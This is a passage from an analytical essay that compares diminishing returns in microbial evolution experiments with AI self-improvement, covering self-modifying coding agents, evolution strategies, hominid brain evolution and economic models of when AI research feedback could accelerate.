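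Bottlenecks can produce the same pattern. *Epistasis*, a review article, describes simulations of *E. coli* metabolism in which growth levelled off as mutations improved the enzymes, because each enzyme depends on others in the same pathway. Suppose a cell makes a product in two stages that take equal time. Doubling the speed of the first stage raises output by 33 per cent, doubling it again adds 20 per cent, and a third doubling adds 11 per cent. Speeding up the first stage alone can never more than double output.

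The other explanation is statistical and doesn't depend on costs or bottlenecks. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* shows that diminishing returns arise in a general model of how many genes affect a trait. The NK landscape in the previous section illustrates this. Suppose fitness is the average of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, and each mutation replaces ten of them. If a design has a fitness of 0.5, the ten new numbers are about as good as the old ones on average. In a design with a fitness of 0.7, the old numbers average 0.7 but the new ones still average 0.5, so a typical mutation reduces fitness by 0.02.

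Now suppose that a particular mutation also brings a fixed benefit of 0.03 wherever it occurs. On average, it raises fitness by 0.03 in a design with a fitness of 0.5, by 0.01 at 0.7 and not at all at 0.8. This gain falls linearly to zero as fitness rises, much like the effect of the yeast deletions. It shrinks because a fit organism has many interactions that happen to work well, and almost any change disturbs some of them.

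This would explain why genes with no apparent connection lose their value together. *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis* (Ardell, Martsul and colleagues, 2024) fits this explanation too. It measured about 100 mutations in 42 yeast strains and six environments. The relation between a mutation's effect and the fitness of its background was nearly the same in every environment, but the fitness at which most mutations switched from helpful to harmful varied. If specific bottlenecks were responsible, we might expect the relation to change more when the yeast had different food or faced different stresses.

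But the statistical explanation also implies that harmful mutations should do more damage in fitter organisms, since they disturb good interactions too. An experiment that crossed two distantly related yeast strains found this. Couce and colleagues did not find it in *E. coli*, where the harmful insertions looked much the same after 50,000 generations. They suggest that the results may differ because a cross mixes genes at random, while their bacteria had all adapted to the test environment. After excluding a population that had duplicated large parts of its genome, they found that more genes had become essential for survival than had stopped being essential, which is a weaker sign that mutations do more damage in fitter organisms.

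The two explanations can both be true. Chou and colleagues have good evidence of a physical cause in one organism, but excess foreign protein probably has little to do with diminishing returns in ordinary yeast. González-González, Batarseh and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of Fitness and Gene Expression Epistasis Generated by Beneficial Mutations*, still considered the causes unclear. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, discuss a yeast study that suggests an explanation between the two, because the mutations that selection favoured seemed to act through only a few underlying traits.

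Like Fisher's geometry, the statistical explanation does not depend on biology, so it could also apply to AI systems. An improver that could predict the side effects of its changes would avoid much of the penalty. A bottleneck would still limit the gains from improving other parts of a design, but an improver that found the bottleneck could work on it instead.

### Citrate and mutators

The glucose medium in Lenski's experiment also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate, which *Microbial Experimental Evolution* calls a key discovery of the experiment. The other eleven had the same citrate available for tens of thousands of generations but never evolved this ability.

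In the terms of the previous section, this population opened up a new dimension. The standard measurements can't show how much faster it then improved, because once the bacteria can eat something their competitors can't, the result of a competition depends heavily on how common and how crowded each type is. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski therefore excluded the population's later generations from their analysis, and the 2015 study excluded it completely. So the power law describes populations that kept getting better at living on glucose, not how innovations of this kind affect the pace of adaptation. One such event is also too few to estimate how often they occur.

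Three of the nine populations in the 2015 study became mutators, with rates of single-letter mutation about 100 times higher than normal. All three were fitter than each of the other six populations at all three times Lenski and colleagues measured fitness. The probability of this happening by chance at any one of those times is about 1.2 per cent. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the mutators' fitness rose by an average of 5.9 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for the others, but this difference is uncertain because there were so few populations.

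This is a small gain for a hundred times as many attempts. Part of the reason is that helpful mutations compete with each other in asexual populations. By Desai and Fisher's formula, with the previous section's values, a hundredfold increase in mutations makes adaptation only about 3.5 times faster. Diminishing returns reduce the effect further. On the fitted power law, a population that had evolved 3.5 times faster from the start would be only about 13 per cent fitter, and from then on its percentage gains over a given period would be almost the same as other populations'.

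Mutators also produce more harmful mutations, which the calculation ignores. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* describes an experiment that compared populations with a range of mutation rates and reached the conclusion in the title. A mutator is perhaps the nearest thing in these experiments to a system that changes how it improves, but it only produces more mutations and does not target the helpful ones.

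The population known as Ara+1 benefited even less from its extra mutations, many of which came from a mobile piece of DNA that copies itself into new places in the genome. Ara+1 gained only 2.5 per cent in fitness between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the least of the nine populations. By the usual rule it should have improved fastest, since it was the least fit by at least 4 per cent. Lenski and colleagues suspect that it has moved into a part of the landscape with fewer or smaller opportunities for improvement. They conjecture that the mobile DNA is responsible, because insertions tend to disable genes outright and may leave less scope for fine adjustments later.

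## What corresponds to mutation, selection and fitness in AI development

Microbes evolving in a flask are on an adaptive walk in the strict sense. To apply the same theory to AI, we first have to decide what counts as the organism. There are at least three candidates. The first is a model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. The second is the harness, the code around a language model that manages its tools, memory and interaction with a task. The third is the training method, the combination of data, architecture and procedure that a laboratory uses to produce the weights.

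### The parts side by side

| Part of the walk | Model weights | Harness | Training method | Match with biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | One setting of all the weights | One version of the code and prompts | One recipe for producing a model | Good |
| Change | Usually a small update to all the weights at once | An edit to the code | A new idea about data, architecture or procedure | Poor, because changes are rarely random |
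| Trial | A test on a batch of examples | A run on a set of tasks | A training run, often on a small scale | Good, but costs differ enormously |
| Selection | Developers keep the best version | An evaluator keeps edits that score well | Researchers adopt whatever wins comparisons | Fair |
| Fitness | Error or test score | Benchmark score | Performance for a given amount of computing power | Poor, because developers choose the measure |
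| Dimension | Independent abilities that an update disturbs | Functions that an edit can break | Choices that depend on one another | Unclear |
| Population | Usually one, sometimes many variants | One agent or an archive of them | Methods in use at different laboratories | Weak |

Dimension is the hardest row to fill in, but researchers can test Fisher's model literally by adding random noise to a language model's weights and counting how often its performance improves. Gan and Isola (2026) did this in *Neural Thickets* with models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They added the same amount of noise to each weight, so the total change was about eight times as long in the largest model as in the smallest. The share of changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size. If n were the number of weights, almost no changes would have helped the largest model, because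 x in Fisher's formula would have been 64 times as large as in the smallest at the same distance from the optimum.

This makes more sense if the large models were far from the optimum for any single task. Gan and Isola found that the changes that most improved one task tended to harm others, so they produced specialists rather than better all-round models. Gan and Isola also trained small networks to continue simple curves. Random changes often made a network better at straight lines if it had practised on many kinds of curve. A network that had practised only on straight lines was already almost perfect at them, so random changes could not help, as Fisher's model predicts at a peak.

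Other researchers doubt that the language model results reveal much about weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained the same gains by adding noise to a model's outputs, choosing the best variants and letting them vote. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search and concluded that it works by finding, by chance, changes that bring out behaviour the model is already capable of. If so, the experiment shows how easy it is to specialise a large model, but it is only weak evidence of how easy it is to make one more capable overall.

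Selection is also less reliable than the table might suggest. In biology, chance eliminates many good mutations while they are still rare, whereas in AI development, noisy tests that let bad changes through may be the more common problem. Automated systems already search through training procedures and settings by repeatedly testing them on held-out data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a gain on such a test is not enough evidence of improvement if the system can keep adding candidates without a matching increase in data, because some candidates will do well by luck.

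The closest thing to a biological population is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes its archive of agents, from which it grows a branching tree and so explores several paths at once. Unlike asexual bacteria, AI developers can combine improvements from separate branches. If two laboratories publish useful ideas, each can adopt the other's. The competition between mutations that slows adaptation in large bacterial populations should therefore matter less in AI development, although the combined improvements still have to work together. *CoEvoBench*, for example, found late gains when agents revised a harness and then retrained the model to suit it.

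### Changes with foresight

Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, whereas developers and AI systems choose what to try. Their simplest choice is how large a change to make. In 1965 the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed a rule for this. Each attempt randomly changes all n numbers that describe a design and keeps the result if it is better. After every n attempts, the rule doubles the typical size of a change if more than a fifth succeeded and halves it if fewer did.

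Agapie (2022), in *Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule*, reviews the mathematics for a landscape with a single round peak. The chance of success is 1 − Φ(x), exactly as in Fisher's model. The average progress per attempt, counting failures as zero, is

(z/n) × φ(x)

where z is the remaining distance and φ depends only on x. (This φ is a measure of progress, not a probability.) It reaches its maximum of 0.202 when about 27 per cent of attempts succeed. At a success rate of 20 per cent it is 0.188, so the rule gives up only about 7 per cent of the best possible speed. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains that Rechenberg's figure is a compromise between this landscape and one shaped like a narrow corridor.

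With 100 traits, the search closes about 0.19 per cent of the remaining gap per attempt, however small the gap is. The table compares this search with one that always uses the best length for z = 1.

| Part of the journey | Attempts, with length adjusted to keep success at 20% | Attempts, with fixed length | Success rate at the end, with fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 to 0.5 | 370 | 390 | 11% |
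| z = 0.5 to 0.25 | 370 | 1,750 | 0.7% |
| z = 0.25 to 0.125 | 370 | Millions | Less than one in a million |

Auger and Hansen (2013) proved in *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* that under a general version of the rule, the gap and the typical change shrink at the same constant rate from any starting point. Their proof covers many landscapes with a single peak, not just round ones. Without a rule that adjusts the typical change, a search can be as slow as random guessing, according to *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017).

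So a very simple improver can keep its success rate steady, but its steps still shrink as the gap narrows. Complexity also still slows it, since its progress per attempt is proportional to 1/n.

Choosing the direction of a change helps much more. Suppose an improver has some idea of where the optimum lies, so that on average 30 per cent of each change's length points towards it, with the same random scatter as before. In the earlier example, with 100 traits and changes of length 0.1, at distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 from the optimum, these aimed changes would succeed 99, 98 and 84 per cent of the time, compared with 31, 16 and 2 per cent for blind changes. But if their length stays fixed, their success rate also eventually falls, to 16 per cent at a distance of 0.125.

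Ordinary training aims its changes by calculating the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. On a round peak, the gradient would point straight at the optimum, and a single step of the right length would reach it, however many weights there were. Real training landscapes are not round, so training takes many steps, but those steps are still far better aimed than random mutations.

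It is less clear how well AI systems target their edits to a harness. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) studied this using public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system picks a task that an agent has failed, usually at random, and shows the failure to a model that proposes an improvement. If the edits respond to what the model saw, they should repair that task more often than the other tasks the agent failed. This idea comes from a classic experiment by Luria and Delbrück, who asked whether bacterial mutations respond to the conditions that select them. The 145 testable edits repaired the chosen task 12 times, while chance would have produced about 16 repairs.

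Out of 58 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, a typical edit fixed about seven and broke about six, but the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In simulations where edits had no effect on average, selection alone raised the best score to a median of 51 per cent. In a separate run where each working agent replaced its parent regardless of score, the best score reached only 23 per cent after 80 rounds. Variation and selection can therefore account for the improvement in this system, much as they do in bacteria.

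This does not show that AI systems lack foresight in general. The system told the model to propose general improvements, and an edit that removed a cause shared by all the failures would help the chosen failure no more than the others. In addition, the model that diagnosed the failures was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. In a controlled experiment, He found that one small model's repair rate was 20 percentage points higher when it was given information about the right failure rather than a similar one. For another model the difference was 7 points, which could have been chance. Repairs improved results on new questions mainly when the failures had a cause that the model could identify and fix.

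### An improver that changes during the walk

Foresight alone would improve the search on the same kind of landscape. In recursive self-improvement, the quality of the search can change, because each successor proposes the next changes. Harris models this with a tree of programs instead of a random walk. Each program has its own probabilities of designing each possible successor, and its fitness is the computing power that humans give its descendants.

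Harris starts from a general equation for the change in a population's average fitness over one generation:

change in average fitness = (variance in fitness ÷ average fitness) + average difference between successors and parents

The first term is the effect of selection and can never be negative. The second is the average effect of whatever produces new designs, with more weight given to fitter parents. Random mutation normally makes the second term negative, since most mutations are harmful. A good designer could make it positive, and a bad one could make it so negative that selection cannot compensate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, edits raised the score by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points over 39 edits, so the second term is hard to distinguish from zero.

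Over many generations, a program's own fitness matters less than that of its descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but designs successors with a fitness of 2, and all later generations keep the fitness of those successors. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. By the third generation, B's line is larger, and it keeps doubling every generation while A's stays the same size.

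Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It is the long-run geometric average of the lineage's fitness, and it equals 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Lineages with exponents below the original program's gradually become a negligible share of the population.

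Fitness can fall forever if every program designs only one, slightly worse successor, because there are then no alternatives to select from. Harris therefore considers two extra conditions. Under the weaker one, every program has at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor no worse than itself. This guarantees only that long-run average fitness is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With η = 0.1, that lower bound is a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely.

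The stronger condition is the locking mentioned earlier, where η is the minimum chance that a program produces a locked copy of itself. Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. At least a tenth of an unlocked program's offspring are locked, so the unlocked group can grow by a factor of at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 grows faster and eventually outnumbers the unlocked group. The same argument works for any fitness below 2, provided some program reaches it, so average fitness approaches 2.

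The gains on the way to that ceiling depend on the tree. In one of Harris's examples, the successive changes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but only because Harris chose those numbers. Without a ceiling, many programs with low fitness may keep appearing even as average fitness rises. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of code from different lineages, and programs that change their design strategy after observing others.

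AI researchers have independently used something like the lineage exponent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a later relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, because an agent's own benchmark score poorly predicts its potential for self-improvement.

Rong He found no sign that better agents make better improvers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. When higher-scoring agents edited themselves, they gained no more than lower-scoring agents did, and the estimated relationship between score and gain was slightly negative. However, agents that edited themselves produced working successors more often than a fixed editor did. Only the harness changed in these runs, so they don't show what happens when a model helps to train a better one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* considers this larger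 loop, in which the improver includes the AI models a laboratory uses for research and the laboratory's processes for training, testing and deploying their successors.

### The choice of scale

Biologists measure gains as percentages of fitness because a mutation's percentage advantage determines how likely it is to spread. AI developers have no such natural unit and often use the percentage of benchmark tasks that a system solves. A system that solves 60 per cent can gain at most 40 more points, however capable it becomes. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove that if every round of revision raises a score that cannot exceed 1, the gains must eventually approach zero. The gains need not shrink at every step.

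Researchers can avoid the cap by measuring algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, 16 times as much computing power might halve the error rate on a benchmark, while each new version of an AI system might halve it with the same computing power as the previous version.

| Version | Score | Gain in points | Computing power the original would need to match it |
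|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 256 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 4,096 |

The gains halve each time when measured in points, but when measured in computing power saved, the same versions are each 16 times as efficient as the last. That is steady progress in percentage terms and rapidly growing progress in absolute terms. Auger and Hansen make a similar point about Rechenberg's search. It only compares designs to find which is better, so stretching or compressing the scores without changing their order has no effect on its path. The same walk can therefore show shrinking, steady or growing gains, depending on the scale used to measure them.

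A benchmark score also doesn't show how much further a system can improve. A system that scores 95 per cent may still be easy to improve, even though the benchmark has little room left to measure it, while one stuck at 60 per cent may have no useful changes left to try. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the set of changes within reach keeps growing. They suggest that a harness can enlarge this set even if the model's weights never change. For example, an agent might write a tool for running tests in isolation, which would let it check repairs it couldn't check before. They assume that fixed weights eventually impose a ceiling, and have proposed an experiment on the question but not run it.

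For recursive self-improvement, the most informative scale for measuring gains would be their effect on the next round of research. Benchmark points and computing power saved do not measure this directly. A five-point benchmark gain could be trivial for research, or it could turn an agent that needs constant supervision into one that can work alone.

### Hominid brains as evidence

Adaptation in microbes slows over time, but microbes are not being selected for intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is evidence against sharply falling returns.

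The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work. Instead, hominid brains kept growing, and human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

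Yudkowsky also cites timing as evidence that improvements did not become ten times harder to find. The step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominid, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If improvements had become ten times harder to find, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He also argues that humans have no close rivals in intelligence, although other species should have nearly caught up if returns had fallen steeply. By comparison, many species are poisonous and none has pulled far ahead of the rest.

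The most important objection Yudkowsky discusses is that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as hominids came to compete mainly with their brains. This could have kept progress going even if each unit of selection achieved less. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with very small benefits rarely spread, and take a long time when they do. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. But by the same formula, one with a tenth of that advantage would need 8,750 generations, or roughly 220,000 years, which is only about an eighth of the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. So the reply is evidence against a collapse in returns, but not necessarily against a substantial decline. Fitness advantages may also overstate cognitive gains if hominids strongly preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer.

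Another objection is that humans owe much of their success to language and writing, which allow knowledge to accumulate. If this was a single threshold, the gains from crossing it do not imply similar gains from further improvements. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have gone only a little way past the threshold, since people cannot copy skills from one brain to another as AI systems could. This is possible, but we cannot infer from the hominid record how much further improvements in communication would help.

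The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody exists to observe the planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky accepts that an earlier stage of evolution could have been extremely unlikely. But under the usual assumptions, such hard steps should be spaced roughly evenly through a planet's history, and the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to plausibly be one of those gaps.

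The last stage might be hard for engineers even if it was easy for natural selection. Yudkowsky expects engineers to do better because they can imagine a whole design and work towards it, while in evolution every intermediate form has to be useful. For example, evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times. This is a good reason to think most steps will be easier for engineers than they were for evolution, but a weaker reason to think the difficulty will follow the same curve, since the early steps might be much easier and the later ones only slightly easier.

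Yudkowsky's argument also lacks a measure of intelligence that we could compare across millions of years. He judges progress partly from brain size and partly from tools, campfires and signs of speech. Brain volume could rise steadily while the gains in ability grew or shrank.

The hominid record is reasonable evidence that *Australopithecus* was not close to a peak in intelligence. This is compatible with the results from microbes, because Lenski's bacteria adapted to nearly constant conditions, whereas hominids competed with rivals who were also becoming more intelligent, and language may have opened up new dimensions for improvement. Steps need not shrink when rivals improve or new dimensions open up. But hominids did not redesign their own brains, so their evolution is evidence about the gains available to natural selection, not about how those gains change when the improver itself gets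 better.

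## When faster research outweighs shrinking steps

As an AI gets better at improving itself, it can search for improvements faster, which may outweigh the growing difficulty of each gain. Whether it does depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much they speed up research.

### Adding feedback to the walk

The power law that fits Lenski's bacteria has the form

w = (1 + bt)^a

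where w is fitness, t is time, b sets the time scale and a is about 0.095. Differentiating gives a speed of ab(1 + bt)^(a − 1). Since 1 + bt equals w^(1/a), we can write the speed in terms of the fitness already reached:

dw/dt = ab × w^(1 − 1/a)

Dividing by w gives the percentage growth rate, ab × w^(−1/a). This falls as w rises, whatever the value of a.

A fitter bacterium does not search for mutations any faster. But suppose that research speed rises in proportion to w^θ, so that doubling w doubles the speed if θ is 1 and quadruples it if θ is 2. The growth rate becomes

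ab × w^(θ − 1/a)

which rises with w only if θ is greater than 1/a, or equivalently if a × θ is greater than 1. If the two are equal, w grows exponentially. If θ is smaller, growth still slows down, though less than it would without feedback.

When a is 0.1, θ must exceed 10, so each doubling of w must speed up research more than 1,024-fold (2^10). If research only doubled in speed each time w doubled, each doubling would still take 512 times as long as the one before, compared with 1,024 times if research didn't speed up at all.

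When a is 1, research only has to become more than twice as fast. The table assumes that the first doubling would take a year without feedback.

| Speed-up of research per doubling of w | θ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 years | 2.00 years | 4.00 years |
| 1.4 times | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 2 times | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
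| 4 times | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In every row, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so returns to research diminish at the same rate. Feedback changes only how quickly the research accumulates.

### The bacterial exponent and the choice of scale

Nobody knows how to convert bacterial fitness into AI capability, so putting the bacterial value of a into this formula doesn't show that AI research must speed up more than 1,000-fold. The exponent only illustrates how much harder the condition is to meet when improvement gets harder quickly.

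Some changes of scale don't affect the conclusion. Measuring w² instead of w, for example, would double a and halve θ, so their product would stay the same. But taking logarithms can change the conclusion. Suppose a capability score is 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years. Its percentage growth rate rises steeply, but its base-10 logarithm is 1, 2, 4 and 8, which grows at a steady 100 per cent a year.

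Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a real example from chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, so researchers often describe their progress as linear. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, if strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially.

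Whether a model predicts infinite capability by some finite date depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too, so both reach infinity on the same date or not at all. However, some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between a system's errors becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, which is much less than infinite intelligence.

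### A fixed peak

The power law has no ceiling. Suppose instead that w starts at 1 and cannot exceed 10, and that research closes the remaining gap at a rate of 10 per cent a month. It then takes about 23 months to make 90 per cent of the possible gain. If research speed also rises in proportion to w, it takes about four and a half months, but the total possible gain is still 9.

With feedback, the points gained per month nearly triple by the time w reaches 5, then fall. The slowdown is unavoidable because research speed depends on w and can never exceed ten times its starting value, while the gap shrinks towards zero.

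*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* simulates a more detailed version. Capability runs from 0 to a ceiling of 1, and without feedback the speed of progress is proportional to the square of the remaining distance. An improvement in capability raises research productivity six months later. Only part of the potential benefit is realized, because AI-generated research still has to pass through evaluation, training and deployment.

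| Strength of feedback | Years to half of the ceiling | Years to 80% of the ceiling | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The paper uses the two points to stand for human-level AI and superintelligence, but the dates are not forecasts. The 24 years in the first row are loosely based on expert surveys, and the feedback strengths only illustrate different kinds of behaviour. Every row has the same ceiling. The strongest feedback brings the first point forward by about 20 years and the second by 91, but it doesn't raise the eventual total.

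In the model, improvement amplifies itself only when the ratio of the feedback that gets through to the rate at which progress becomes harder is above 1. Below 1, the effect of a small improvement dies away over successive cycles. In the simulation, the rate at which progress becomes harder is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the ceiling and 10 at 80 per cent of the way. With a feedback strength of 6, the ratio starts at 1.5, rises to about 2, and falls to 0.6 by the 80 per cent point, so self-amplification ends well before progress does.

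Feedback can also speed up progress without reaching the threshold. With a strength of 0.5, the ratio stays below 0.2, yet the system reaches the second point 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. More money or staff can also speed up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress is poor evidence of self-amplification.

The total gain stays the same only if the better improver climbs the same hill. On a rugged landscape, it might find a way off a local peak where a worse one would stop. A scientific breakthrough could also raise the ceiling. In the simulated model, a higher ceiling immediately increases the ratio and can start a new period of self-amplification.

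### The economists' condition

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition much like a × θ > 1 for AI development, but with an extra link in the loop. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, greater efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models contribute more to research. Growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up without any increase in outside inputs if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

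Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. The return to research, which corresponds to a, measures how much algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run with extra research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The product of the other two factors corresponds to θ.

This formulation avoids part of the problem of choosing a scale. Capability is the output of one link and the input of another, so any change in how we measure it cancels out. That leaves algorithmic efficiency, which we can naturally measure by the computing power it saves. But the choice of scale still matters when asking whether capability itself accelerates.

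If algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research is that rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and inputs to triple every year, which gives a return of 1.

A return to research of 1 would put a fully automated laboratory exactly on the border of accelerating growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a conventional model in which better algorithms let the same computing power run more AI researchers. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, θ is 1, and growth accelerates only if the return is greater than 1. The middle row of the first table shows this case.

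### The calibration and its weak inputs

AI has not fully automated research, so Cunningham and colleagues also have to estimate how research currently responds to AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model's score tends to rise by about 4.5 points when the computing power used to train it doubles. If algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as computing power, the third factor is 6.5 on the scale they use. The condition is then met only if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

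For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and in 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56.

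A product of 0.56 would still matter. An initial 1 per cent improvement would lead to another 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent, and so on, adding up to about 2.3 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow more than twice as fast as it would without feedback, but only while outside inputs kept growing.

The calculation depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole development process. The table shows how the threshold changes if research inputs still triple every year.

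| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent and the conclusion reverses. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

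The evidence for the 9 per cent estimate is even weaker than the evidence for the threshold. The estimate relies on a fourfold gain reported by the staff themselves, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Laboratories also need computing power for experiments, so doubling staff productivity does not double research output.

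However, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If productivity rose by half over the first ten points and then from 1.5 to 4 times its starting level over the last six, the recent gain would be about 16 or 17 per cent per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be increasing, because later models have been much more useful for research than early ones.

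They also suggest estimating the response of research to capability from laboratories' spending. If laboratories allocate their budgets efficiently, this response equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, multiplied by a number that compares better models with more copies of the same model. Older estimates put this number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI models would have to take up about half of research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. Outsiders have almost no data on the actual share, but this method makes the condition look harder to meet than the surveys do.

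The third factor has a problem too, because better algorithms may not fully substitute for computing power. Past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If computing power is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further has no effect. They also point out that researchers may have focused on methods for large training runs because they expected computing power to grow, and that researchers might look for different methods if it were fixed.

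In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Their caution seems right. The estimate is some evidence that feedback was below the threshold on average in 2025 and early 2026, but plausible changes to a single input can reverse the result.

### Bottlenecks, low ceilings and growth spurts

Even a correct estimate would describe only the present, because the elasticities can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider several ways an acceleration could begin and then fade.

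Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once that process is ten times as efficient, another 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent overall, because the first process now uses ten-elevenths of the computing power. Overall efficiency can never more than double, much like the output of the two-stage metabolic pathway described earlier. AI progress would speed up only temporarily unless AI also learned to improve the first process.

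Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If the code for a calculation already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot. AI might speed up the algorithms with little room to improve first, because it is easy to check whether code runs faster and much harder to check whether a new model architecture is better.

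An acceleration could also be limited to algorithmic efficiency. AI systems might become very good at finding more efficient algorithms, which is enough to sustain the feedback loop, without improving as quickly at tasks where success is hard to measure or good data are scarce. The effect on the wider economy would then not accelerate.

Human labour could be a bottleneck if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by separating the share of tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one reduces the value of work on the others. With Tadepalli's values, unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by about 6 if AI could do half of the tasks, and by about 370 if it could do 90 per cent. If AI becomes more efficient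 but the share of tasks it can do stays the same, output eventually approaches the limit for that share. Doing more tasks without becoming more efficient also fails, because it spreads a fixed amount of AI labour more thinly.

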